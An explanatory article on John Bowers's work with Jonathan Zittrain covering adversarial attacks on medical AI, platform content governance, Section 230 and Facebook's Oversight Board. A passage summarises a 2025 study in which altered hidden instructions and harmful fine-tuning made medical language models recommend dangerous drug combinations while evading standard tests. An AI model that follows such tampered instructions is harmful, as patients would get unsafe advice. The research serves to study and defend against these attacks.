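# John Bowers and his research with Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

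## Who is John Bowers, and what did he do at the Berkman Klein Center?

John Bowers is a technology policy researcher who worked at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society before going to Yale Law School. He wrote all of his main publications, which date from 2019 to 2021, with Jonathan Zittrain, the center's co-founder, and several with other colleagues too. They cover attempts to fool medical machine-learning systems, how online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube decide what content to allow, and the disappearance of posts and pages from the web.

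In the 2019 paper on medicine, Bowers and his coauthors called for specialists in health, law, ethics and technology to work out a policy on such attacks before they became common. In 2020 he and Zittrain were writing about outside review of Facebook's decisions while the company was still building its Oversight Board, the external body that reviews its difficult content decisions. Monika Bickert, who managed Facebook's content policies, cited one of their articles in a white paper on regulation. Bowers and Zittrain mention the citation in their reply, *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook’s Content Regulation White Paper*, written for Just Security, an online forum on law and security.

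### The center and its co-founder

The center brings together lawyers, social scientists, programmers and artists. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020) lists legal and policy analysis, case studies, focus groups, surveys and the analysis of social networks among its methods. The center also builds tools, including Lumen, which gives the public access to the requests that people and companies send to online services to remove material. Law students work for real clients in the center's Cyberlaw Clinic. The same report covers the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School, which runs Perma.cc, a service that keeps permanent copies of web pages so that citations to them keep working. When Bowers later wrote about preserving removed posts and linked pages, he was working at a place that already kept similar records.

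Zittrain co-founded the center more than 25 years before his interview with The Harvard Crimson, *Fifteen Questions* (2023), and he is still its faculty director. According to Harvard Law School's profile, *Jonathan L. Zittrain*, he is a professor of law, computer science and public policy, and a vice dean responsible for the law school's library. His best-known book, *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It* (2008), predicted that general-purpose personal computers would give way to devices and services controlled by new gatekeepers.

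Some of Zittrain's long-standing interests are closely related to his work with Bowers. His law school profile lists the ethics and governance of AI, the role of internet intermediaries, and privacy rules based on the loyalty that online services owe their users. Before Bowers's first known publication, Zittrain also co-led the center's cybersecurity group with the security expert Bruce Schneier and two former US intelligence officials. In 2017–2018, that group repeatedly discussed the Russian influence campaign before the 2016 US election, as well as the role platforms should play in policing truth and advertising. Bowers therefore joined conversations that were already under way, and it is hard to tell from the joint works which ideas he contributed.

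### The AI initiative

In 2017 the center and the MIT Media Lab launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which conducted research and gave grants to others. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the initiative for the consultancy Caribou Digital, put the money raised at $26 million. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by The Omidyar Group, and the technology investor Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million.

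The initiative ran until 2022 and awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees. Of that, $14.5 million went to the two host institutions as annual grants. The center received its share from 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab in 2017 and 2018. Smaller grants went to organisations that the two hosts and the director, Tim Hwang, already knew, and to the winners of an open competition on AI and the news. The evaluators write that the selection process was intended to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", meaning quick decisions in response to opportunities or problems, without too much formality.

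In its first year the initiative concentrated on four subjects:

- the use of algorithms by courts and other government bodies
- the effect of automation on news and information
- the gap in knowledge between companies and governments
- self-driving vehicles

Medicine was not one of the four, but Bowers co-wrote a 2019 paper on medical machine learning whose co-authors included the heads of both host institutions, Zittrain and Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab. Zittrain and Ito were also teaching a seminar together on AI ethics and governance that semester. Harvard Law School announced the paper and described the initiative in the same notice, but did not state that the initiative had funded the work, so the connection is through the people and institutions involved.

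Etulain and colleagues counted more than 250 publications and over a dozen products from the initiative.

The grantees' influence is harder to judge because the evaluators relied heavily on what grantees told them in surveys, interviews and final reports. About one grantee in four linked a specific change in policy or practice to its work, including changes at Twitter, Google and Facebook. The evaluators also found people in industry harder to engage than people in government. All the public-sector changes they found were local and in the United States. The Berkman Klein Center remained interested in AI after the funding ended, and in November 2026 it was still adding to a collection of 229 items on the subject.

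### Posts and dates

Bowers's career at Harvard has to be reconstructed from short biographies and the front matter of his publications. The earliest firm date is March 2019, when the law school described him as a researcher at the center in its notice of the *Science* paper. He was still there on 16 January 2020, the date of Bowers and Zittrain's *Answering Impossible Questions* (2020), which gives the center as his address and names him as the contact author. Just Security's undated biography, *John Bowers*, also lists him as a researcher at the center. It probably dates from the same period, since Just Security published his article with Zittrain in March 2020.

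At some point before Yale, Bowers became a Senior Research Coordinator, according to later biographies, which do not describe his duties. By 2021 he was studying for a J.D., the standard American law degree, at Yale Law School and was an affiliate of the Harvard center, according to the author note to his *Columbia Journalism Review* article with Stanton and Zittrain. Affiliates often have their main work elsewhere. In 2017–2018 they included the lead engineer of a hospital laboratory and the chief executive of a New York software company.

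No available biography gives Bowers's undergraduate education, the dates he joined and left the center's staff, or the years he entered and finished law school. A J.D. normally takes three years full-time, so a student enrolled in 2021 would ordinarily have graduated by 2024, but no source confirms that he did or documents what he did after Yale. He is probably no longer affiliated with Harvard, since the Berkman Klein Center's directory of current members, *People*, did not list him as of December 2026.

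### Stated interests

Bowers's descriptions of his work changed somewhat across the biographies. At Just Security, his subjects were platform regulation, adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems (attacks that use deliberately altered inputs to make a system err) and secure digital archiving. These correspond almost one to one with his projects. Once he was at Yale, the descriptions became broader and more legal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *John Bowers* lists content governance, intermediary liability and artificial intelligence. Content governance is the making and enforcing of the rules by which a platform moderates, ranks and recommends posts. Intermediary liability is an online service's legal responsibility for what its users do. In the United States, it depends largely on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields such services from most liability for users' posts.

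Lawfare's *John Bowers* is nearly identical to the Knight Institute's biography, but lists cybersecurity instead of intermediary liability. The difference probably means little, because the Knight Institute works on free speech and Lawfare on national security, and a contributor may well pick interests that suit the readers. It is harder to explain why archiving is no longer listed, since he published on it in 2021. Lawfare's biography lists no articles by him.

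### Main publications

- **March 2019:** "Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning", in *Science*, with Samuel Finlayson, Joichi Ito, Zittrain, Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane. It concerns the ways in which small, deliberate changes to an input could mislead medical AI.
- **January 2020:** *Answering Impossible Questions*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, with Zittrain. It divides the history of platform governance into three eras and argues for better processes of decision.
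- **9 March 2020:** *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook’s Content Regulation White Paper*, with Zittrain. The date comes from Just Security's *Jonathan Zittrain*, a list of his articles there.
- **2021:** "Platform Accountability Through Digital 'Poison Cabinets'", for the Knight Institute, with Elaine Sedenberg and Zittrain. It proposes that platforms preserve records of what they take down and why.
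- **26 April 2021:** "The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web", with Zittrain and Clare Stanton of Perma.cc, on broken and altered links in *The New York Times*. The date is that of the university repository's record, Harvard DASH's *Bowers, John*.
- **2021:** an article on the same problem for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, with Stanton and Zittrain.

Bowers's name comes first on four of the six, but those four list their authors alphabetically, so the order is weak evidence of who did what. The subjects also overlap more than is clear from the titles. More than a year before the link study appeared, Bowers and Zittrain proposed in the abstract of *Answering Impossible Questions* that platforms systematically archive data about the disinformation they detect.

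## What did Bowers and his co-authors argue about attacks on medical machine learning?

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a three-page policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that people in American health care already have reasons to manipulate the software that evaluates their data. They called for preparing for such manipulation without holding back medical AI.

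Researchers call the altered inputs in these attacks adversarial examples. They first described them formally in 2004, when they studied how spammers got past email filters by adding innocent text or swapping words. The main illustration in the *Science* article is a photograph of a mole that a model correctly rated as benign with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added a faint, calculated pattern that changed each pixel slightly. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the model rated it as malignant with 100% confidence.

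Such a pattern would almost never arise by accident, so a model can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool on purpose. Innocent-looking changes, such as rotating a photograph to a particular angle or replacing words in a medical note with synonyms, can also be enough to fool a model.

### The 2018 experiments

The mole image comes from an earlier preprint, a paper released before peer review, that Bowers did not co-write. In that preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three image classifiers modelled on leading published systems and measured how often the classifiers were right before and after altering the images.

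| Task | Unaltered images | Altered, with access to the model | Altered, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

For the last column, the researchers designed the alterations on a separately trained model of the same type, so an attacker would not necessarily need a copy of the target system. However, they attacked their own classifiers, not products in clinical use.

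Finlayson (2019) wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that after the preprint came out, its authors were introduced to Zittrain, Bowers and Ito, and they decided to write a follow-up for medical and policy readers. Zittrain's *Selected Publications* also lists a 2018 working paper he wrote with Bowers and three others on major websites' lack of backup for the system that directs web addresses to the right servers.

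The preprint was mostly about images, while the *Science* article gives more space to insurance claims. Finlayson said this changed because most machine learning in the health care industry was processing claims inside insurance companies, and because critics of the preprint had asked whether anyone would really carry out its attacks. He did not attribute the change to the new co-authors, and the preprint had already discussed billing.

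### From creative billing to technical attacks

American insurers and their contractors process billions of medical claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Doctors and hospitals want the highest payment possible, while insurers want to pay as little as they can. By 2019 insurers were increasingly using machine learning to look for fraud in the billing codes that describe each visit. Doctors and hospitals choose those codes, so they control the input to a model that helps decide their income.

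Finlayson and colleagues showed that many already take advantage of this. Some submit invented claims, and others practise *upcoding*, which means systematically billing for more expensive services related to the ones they performed. The authors described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

In one of their examples, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has left out another true code that would probably have led to a refusal. The patient may benefit as much as the doctor does.

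Bowers and his co-authors inferred that the motive for more technical manipulation may already exist. In their example, an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. Dishonest clinics might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking whose mole it is, the clinics might then make invisible changes to the right patient's photograph.

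Attackers may also have motives other than greed. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller might word the record to get past a model that blocks risky prescriptions. A company might alter post-treatment images in a drug trial, perhaps to rescue a borderline result for a useful drug. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues also imagined an insurer altering eye images so that fewer patients would qualify for surgery.

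There is plenty of evidence of creative billing, but the idea that it would progress to calculated alterations was a forecast. Bowers and his co-authors acknowledged that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found" in health care.

### When to intervene

If the attacks had not happened, it was unclear whether anyone should act against them yet. Bowers and his co-authors looked to the early internet for guidance. In 1984 the computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark described a way of designing networks that keeps the network itself simple and lets users solve problems at its end points. The article used the term "procrastination principle", from Zittrain's 2008 book, for the idea that there is often an advantage in leaving a problem alone until it needs solving.

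In medicine, early action could produce more resilient systems. It could also commit regulators to a mistaken idea of what attacks will look like, slow development and leave systems too rigid to cope with unforeseen threats.

Finlayson and colleagues argued against the strictest option, keeping vulnerable models out of use until they are robust. The models could improve care for millions of people, and the wait would be long because a defence has to work against every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that succeeds. The general defences available in 2019 also made models less accurate. Zittrain agreed, saying in the Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019) that people should "release and iterate as we learn". Trying to prevent every attack could delay benefits such as diagnosis for rural patients with no specialist nearby.

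Procrastination works best when people can fix a problem quickly once it appears, but Bowers and his co-authors called medical IT notoriously difficult to update. They noted in the preprint that in 2013 most hospitals still used an edition of the standard diagnostic codes published in 1978, although a revised edition had been available since 1990. Vulnerabilities in such systems could last for years.

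The authors did propose, as an early step, storing a hash of medical data at the moment of capture. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. An investigator could later compute the hash of the file that reached the algorithm and compare it with the stored one. Regulators could require hashing by extending existing US rules for clinical laboratories, though hospitals would need systems to store the hashes securely. The preprint contains an earlier version of the idea, so it did not originate with Bowers.

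This check would catch the altered mole photograph, but Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that it would miss tampering done before the camera records the image. The hash would also match if a doctor tilted the camera, or took several photographs and sent the most favourable. Billing codes usually have no earlier version to compare, because the doctor's choice of codes is the original record. The proposal therefore protects images best, whereas the authors' evidence of existing manipulation comes from billing. A mismatch would not prove fraud, since routine processing such as compression also changes a file.

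### Is the threat realistic?

Matthew Lungren, associate director of Stanford's center for AI in medicine and imaging, found the scenarios a bit far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). But he saw an urgent need to test medical AI more rigorously before its release.

Finlayson had heard similar objections to the preprint, and he conceded a good deal. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he answered "Nowhere close!" He thought first of models used on patients unlike those in their training data, models that learn misleading patterns, and discriminatory bias. He called the attacks on imaging explicitly hypothetical, because he could find no insurer or regulator using image-reading models to approve anything. He also doubted that people would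 use such attacks to injure patients, since pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

He defended the argument about billing by noting that insurers were already using models for first decisions on claims, that hospitals were spending up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some hospitals he knew of were investing in software to improve their results. He answered the point about easier frauds by saying that many doctors who would never send in another patient's image, which is plainly dishonest, might be comfortable rotating an image or choosing the best of several. He and his co-authors had written the article partly because senior people at hospitals and insurers generally did not know that adversarial examples existed, even though they were investing heavily in machine learning.

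This disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. Finlayson included any data that someone crafts to influence an algorithm, even combinations of billing codes that doctors find by trial and error. By that definition, insurers' models were already being attacked, although he admitted that the attacks were fairly boring technically. If only calculated alterations like the one to the mole image count, Lungren's doubt was reasonable.

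### Evidence since 2019

Later researchers have found similar weaknesses in newer kinds of medical AI. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used 1,200 patient notes from a hospital database, keeping 200 of them for testing. They manipulated language models either by changing instructions that the user does not see or by training the models on harmful answers. These figures are for changed instructions:

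| Recommendation | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 100% | 4% | 88% | 6% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 81% | 1% | 61% |
| MRI scan | 25% | 89% | 30% | 94% |

Training on harmful answers had broadly similar effects but barely changed GPT-4o's scores on standard medical question sets, so routine testing could easily miss the tampering. Rewording the input made attacks on GPT-4o less successful, but this defence was much weaker if the attacker had also trained the model on reworded inputs. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to models in late 2026.

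The attackers in this study also had more power than those in the *Science* article. They controlled the model or its instructions, whereas a doctor who shapes a claim controls only the input.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that 11 of 15 medical devices they examined were vulnerable to false data, often through connected equipment such as a glucose meter or a camera. They analysed known flaws and did not break into devices in use. They also found, from summaries that manufacturers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that for more than 65% of devices with machine learning, the manufacturer either used an inadequate method to assess security or gave no information about its method.

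Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested some defences on skin images. They found that the defences made attacks less successful but had to be balanced against accuracy on normal images. Bowers and his co-authors had described the same trade-off in *Science* six years earlier.

There is much less evidence of real attacks. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events involving devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 92% were malfunctions, and the most common named problem was poor image quality. Deliberate manipulation is not among the main problems they list, but 295 reports contained no named problem. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues describe a confirmed case of someone using an adversarial example against a working health care system. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial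 Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still treats malicious use as a theoretical possibility. However, some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed because the altered data can look normal.

The forecast about insurance fraud therefore remains unconfirmed, though researchers still repeat the reasoning behind it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites the *Science* article and calls the economic incentives real, but it also wrongly attributes work on genomics to the article.

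Some researchers now think it is time to regulate. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) calls on the European Union and the FDA to add explicit robustness requirements to their laws or guidelines. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance already lists attempts to evade a model and the poisoning of its training data among the risks for AI-enabled devices.

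### Zittrain's essay on intellectual debt

Four months after the *Science* article, Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) made adversarial examples part of a broader argument about AI. Intellectual debt is his term for what people take on when they use something that works without knowing why. One of his examples is aspirin, which was discovered in 1897 but not explained until 1995. He thinks such debt is often worth having, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries that machine learning extends this way of working to many more fields, because most models give answers without any theory to explain them.

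The first danger he describes is adversarial examples. When people do not know how a model reaches its answers, they cannot easily predict which unusual inputs will fool it. He cites the 2018 preprint on skin images, and he cites the *Science* article for the possibility that insurance payments could motivate real attacks.

He also worries about how automated systems will interact. Two booksellers on Amazon once used formulas to price the same biology book. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Interactions among thousands of machine-learning models would be much harder to predict than those between two simple formulas. He worries most that researchers will settle for useful answers and stop looking for explanations.

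The concept is Zittrain's, and he is the essay's sole author. The version published as a book chapter in 2022 does not name Bowers, and its footnotes credit both medical papers to "SG Finlayson and others".

The essay also adds a condition to the advice to release and iterate. Zittrain wants a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on models it cannot explain, and he suggests that academics hold copies of widely used data sets and algorithms that companies would otherwise keep hidden. Without such measures, he fears that people will build models into larger systems and forget about them, while the experts who could have checked the answers no longer do the work.

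## How did Bowers and Zittrain think platforms should decide what content to allow?

Bowers and Zittrain doubted that people would ever agree on what platforms should remove, and thought it more useful to find a way of deciding that even the losing side could accept. They made this argument in *Answering Impossible Questions* in January 2020, and two months later applied it to Facebook's ideas about regulation in another article. Both articles respond to the fact that American law leaves most of these decisions to the platforms.

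### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Its central rule bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. As Bowers and Zittrain explain, *The New York Times* can be liable for a defamatory statement in one of its own articles, but not for one that a reader posts in its website's comments. This protection does not cover the paper edition or violations of federal criminal law.

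Services keep this protection when they moderate. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress wanted services to be able to remove offensive material without becoming responsible for everything they left up.

Without Section 230, courts might have spent decades working out when a platform should be held responsible for harmful posts. Bowers and Zittrain wrote that the law had instead placed the question "in amber".

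### Three eras

Bowers and Zittrain placed the law in a history of three eras taken from Zittrain's *Three Eras of Digital Governance* (2019). In the Rights era, from the early 1990s to about 2010, people who worked on internet policy mostly wanted to protect online speech from interference by governments and companies. The harm from users' posts seemed limited, partly because readers could easily tell a comments section or personal website from a professional news article.

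Google's search results and Facebook's feed then mixed the two kinds of material in one ranked list. At first the ranking favoured whatever drew the most engagement, so propagandists could reach large audiences without owning a newspaper or a broadcaster.

The Public Health era began around 2010, as people became more concerned about harms that are visible only across a whole population. A single tweet doubting vaccines may not matter much, but a coordinated campaign of such tweets could lower vaccination rates. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Three eras of digital governance* (2019), a shorter version of his paper, Zittrain wrote that a rights advocate might dismiss harmful speech as something people must tolerate to be free, while someone thinking in terms of public health would gather evidence of benefits and harms and look for ways to reduce the harms.

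By 2020 many people thought in the second way, but the law still reflected the first. Some critics wanted to repeal Section 230, but Bowers and Zittrain doubted that even full repeal would make platforms accountable for disinformation. Much false speech is legal in the United States, so people would often have no grounds to sue. They also cited the Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller, who had warned that platforms facing more liability would remove a lot of unobjectionable speech.

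They hoped that a third era, of Process, would get past this stalemate, and thought they saw its "first stirrings". Zittrain had ended his own paper with a general call for new institutions. In their joint article, he and Bowers took disinformation as their main case and added specific proposals: a duty of loyalty to users, the transfer of some decisions to outside bodies, and an archive of disinformation and platforms' responses to it.

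### Legitimate decisions and correct ones

Bowers and Zittrain distinguished a legitimate decision from a correct one. A decision is legitimate if people can accept the process behind it, even if they think the result is wrong. They argued that legitimacy matters most when the public will never agree on the right answer, as with many disputes over free speech and harm. Zittrain had compared this to law and politics, which settle disputes without reconciling everyone's views.

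This does not remove the disagreement entirely, because people who disagree about speech are also likely to disagree about who should sit on a deciding body and which principles it should apply. Bowers and Zittrain anticipated part of this when they predicted that critics would attack the Oversight Board's membership.

In 2020 most platforms decided what content to allow through what Bowers and Zittrain called corporate "customer service" processes, designed to reduce bad publicity and protect profits. Some technology companies had begun to appoint ethics officers, such as Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, or committees, such as Microsoft's committee on AI and ethics. Bowers and Zittrain considered such measures "weak medicine", because an ethics officer works within the company's existing hierarchy and incentives, and a company can ignore an outside board's non-binding advice.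 They wanted companies to balance free speech and public harm properly even when doing so cost shareholders money.

### Platforms as content fiduciaries

One of their proposals would leave decisions with the platforms but give them a duty to put their users' interests before their own. Someone with this kind of duty is called a fiduciary. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries by law because their patients and clients know less than they do and depend on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had proposed a similar duty for companies that collect personal data, calling them "information fiduciaries", and he and Zittrain had promoted the idea together in 2016. Bowers and Zittrain extended it from privacy to the selection of content.

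In their example, a user searches for a particular propaganda article that claims to prove "Pizzagate", a false story about a child abuse ring at a Washington pizzeria. A platform loyal to the user could reasonably show the article, perhaps alongside fact-checks. Another user might open a feed out of boredom. If the platform recommends the same article because that user will probably click on it, the platform may expose them to manipulation without their realising it.

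Bowers and Zittrain compared a content fiduciary to a librarian, who should fetch *Mein Kampf* for a reader who asks for it. If the reader just wants "something interesting to read", most people would hope the librarian picks a different book. A content fiduciary could therefore keep propaganda available without recommending it, rather than having to choose only between leaving it up and taking it down.

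Khan and Pozen (2019) had already published the main criticism of the fiduciary idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, which attacked Balkin's original proposal. Bowers and Zittrain do not cite it. Lina Khan was then a fellow at Columbia Law School and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen was a professor at Columbia. In a summary of the essay, they pointed out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers pay the company and users do not, so it has little financial reason to put users first.

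Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison with doctors was poor. A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to track people across the web to connect them with their friends. Patients generally understand the relationship they are entering, whereas surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen thought many of the harms came from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and their larger worry was that lawmakers who adopted the fiduciary idea might neglect stronger reforms.

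Their point about the business model applies at least as strongly to content. An ad-supported platform makes money by showing bored users things they will click on, which is what the duty would restrict in Bowers and Zittrain's example.

Balkin (2020) defended the idea in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* by arguing that the duty arises because users depend on, and are vulnerable to, the companies that collect their data, so a platform can owe the duty without resembling a doctor in every way. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) answered the point about shareholders by arguing that the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a company to obey its legal duties even if profits fall. This answer is good if legislators impose the duty but much weaker if a platform adopts it voluntarily, and Bowers and Zittrain left both possibilities open.

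A duty to users does not necessarily protect anyone else, and neither answer deals with this problem. Bowers and Zittrain mentioned social media posts that fuelled lethal violence in Myanmar. The victims may never have seen the posts, and some of those who did may have wanted more. Loyalty to each user is therefore an incomplete response to the harms that defined the Public Health era. Bowers and Zittrain suggested that an outside body could help a platform work out what its duty required.

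### Delegating decisions

The Oversight Board was Bowers and Zittrain's main example of such a body. Under the charter Facebook published in September 2019, both users and the company could refer cases to the Board, and its rulings would serve as precedents. They called the Board an important step but saw "good reasons to be skeptical" that its rulings would change Facebook's policies quickly or significantly.

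A month later Facebook published its white paper, which dealt with regulation outside the United States. Bickert (2020), in *Charting a Way Forward*, described three things that governments could demand of platforms:

- systems and procedures, such as published rules, a way to report posts and notice to users whose posts are removed
- performance targets, such as a limit on how common rule-breaking posts may be
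- the removal of specified kinds of content, even if that content is legal

Facebook generally preferred the first. Bickert warned that companies might meet targets by defining harmful speech more narrowly or making it harder to report. Governments could also encourage or require companies to let users appeal to an authority outside the company.

In their reply for Just Security, Bowers and Zittrain acknowledged that many readers had no goodwill left for Facebook. Their "ambitious reading" was that governments could use procedural rules to push platforms to give up a substantial part of their policymaking power for the long term. They wanted platforms to move important decisions to outside bodies, give moderation data to independent researchers and test new forms of governance openly on a small scale. They suggested starting with political advertising, since Facebook did not check political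 ads for truth. They also thought procedural rules might survive a First Amendment challenge in the United States, because the government would not be dictating which speech was acceptable.

One objection was that Facebook was asking for the regulation it found easiest to live with. A commentator at Lawfare called the white paper constructive but thought the company's motive was obvious as important decisions about online speech approached. Bowers and Zittrain replied to such suspicions by arguing that ideas in the public interest can also suit a company, and that accepting modest reforms does not rule out tougher ones later. They conceded that a company might satisfy open-ended rules with "uninspired tweaks".

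### What the Oversight Board has achieved

The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its decisions on individual posts are binding on Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Its wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Some of those recommendations have changed Meta's policies. The Oversight Board said in a report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had implemented 75% of them. One concerned the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", which had led to more removals worldwide than any other single word. Meta had treated it as praise whenever it appeared with the name of a person or group the company had listed as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%.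 Meta also began telling users which rule they had allegedly broken.

The Board hears very few cases. Social Media Today reported almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and 53 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Board chooses cases that could affect many other users. But Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights, quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), said that a body overseeing so many users' posts would need to be far larger, much faster and able to change how Meta's platforms operate.

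Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, accepted part of this criticism. In *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, he told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts mattered much in themselves. He thought the Board was most useful when it connected a case to a wider problem, especially outside the United States. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had followed the Board's creation, gave the Board a C but still thought the project was worth doing, because civil society groups had previously needed to know someone at Facebook to be heard.

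In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes. It ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States, replaced them with notes written by users, and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The announcement surprised the Board, according to Platformer. The Board first welcomed the new approach to fact-checking, then in April said that Meta had acted "hastily". Bowers and Zittrain had worried in 2020 about whether the Board's rulings would influence policy, and in this case Meta changed its policy without asking the Board.

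The Board's figure for implemented recommendations also calls for some caution. In 2023 the Board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring its election work and to report on it publicly. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created one. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election enforcement worked. By then Meta had mistakenly removed an account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

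The Board also depends on Meta for money. Meta puts the funds in a trust and cannot take them back if it dislikes a decision, but it chooses whether to provide more. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget and might stop paying after 2028. In May the Board announced another $13 million to keep it running through 2028.

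The Board's remit has nevertheless grown. It originally reviewed only content, but in 2026 it began a trial of reviewing disabled accounts. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a case, announced on 2 December, that Meta referred after banning an Instagram account because of its name and profile picture.

### Changes in American law

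Congress has not repealed Section 230, although in late 2026 the campaign group Fight for the Future was still opposing efforts to phase it out. Courts have done more than Congress to change the law's effect.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that when a platform selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. A state may not override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

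This makes a law on content fiduciaries harder to defend, because such a law would regulate how platforms select posts. The Court did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which are closer to Bowers and Zittrain's example of the bored user. It also left lower courts to decide whether requiring platforms to explain their removals would burden their speech too much. It is therefore still unresolved whether procedural rules could survive a First Amendment challenge, as Bowers and Zittrain hoped.

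The decision also gave plaintiffs a new argument. Later in 2024 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl. TikTok had recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her. The court reasoned that Section 230 does not cover recommendations if they are a platform's own expression, because the law protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech.

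In August 2026 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick, a longtime supporter of the law, argued in Techdirt that the ruling removed the law's most valuable feature, the ability to have weak cases dismissed early. Platforms may now have to spend much more on cases they would eventually win.

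Congress has concentrated on children. The House passed an online safety bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure left its future uncertain. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) described a disagreement over whether platforms should have a "duty of care". That duty would be narrower than the one Bowers and Zittrain proposed, because a company can take reasonable care not to harm its users without putting their interests before its own.

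### Did an era of Process arrive?

The third era arrived only in part. In Harvard Law School's *Gaining power losing control*, Zittrain later described it as one in which people negotiate rules for governing platforms, write them down and carry them out in public. The Oversight Board does this fairly well for the few disputes it hears. Meta's changes in January 2025 did not meet this standard, and they affected far more people than any single Board ruling. No other platform has adopted the Board's model.

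The European Union has come closer with its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons for removals, handle complaints and let users take disputes to certified outside bodies, although those bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. These requirements resemble the procedures in Facebook's white paper more than the lasting transfer of power that Bowers and Zittrain wanted. In the United States, the main argument is again about when platforms should be liable, which Bowers and Zittrain had hoped to avoid by working within Section 230.

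## Why did Bowers and his co-authors want removed posts and linked pages to be preserved?

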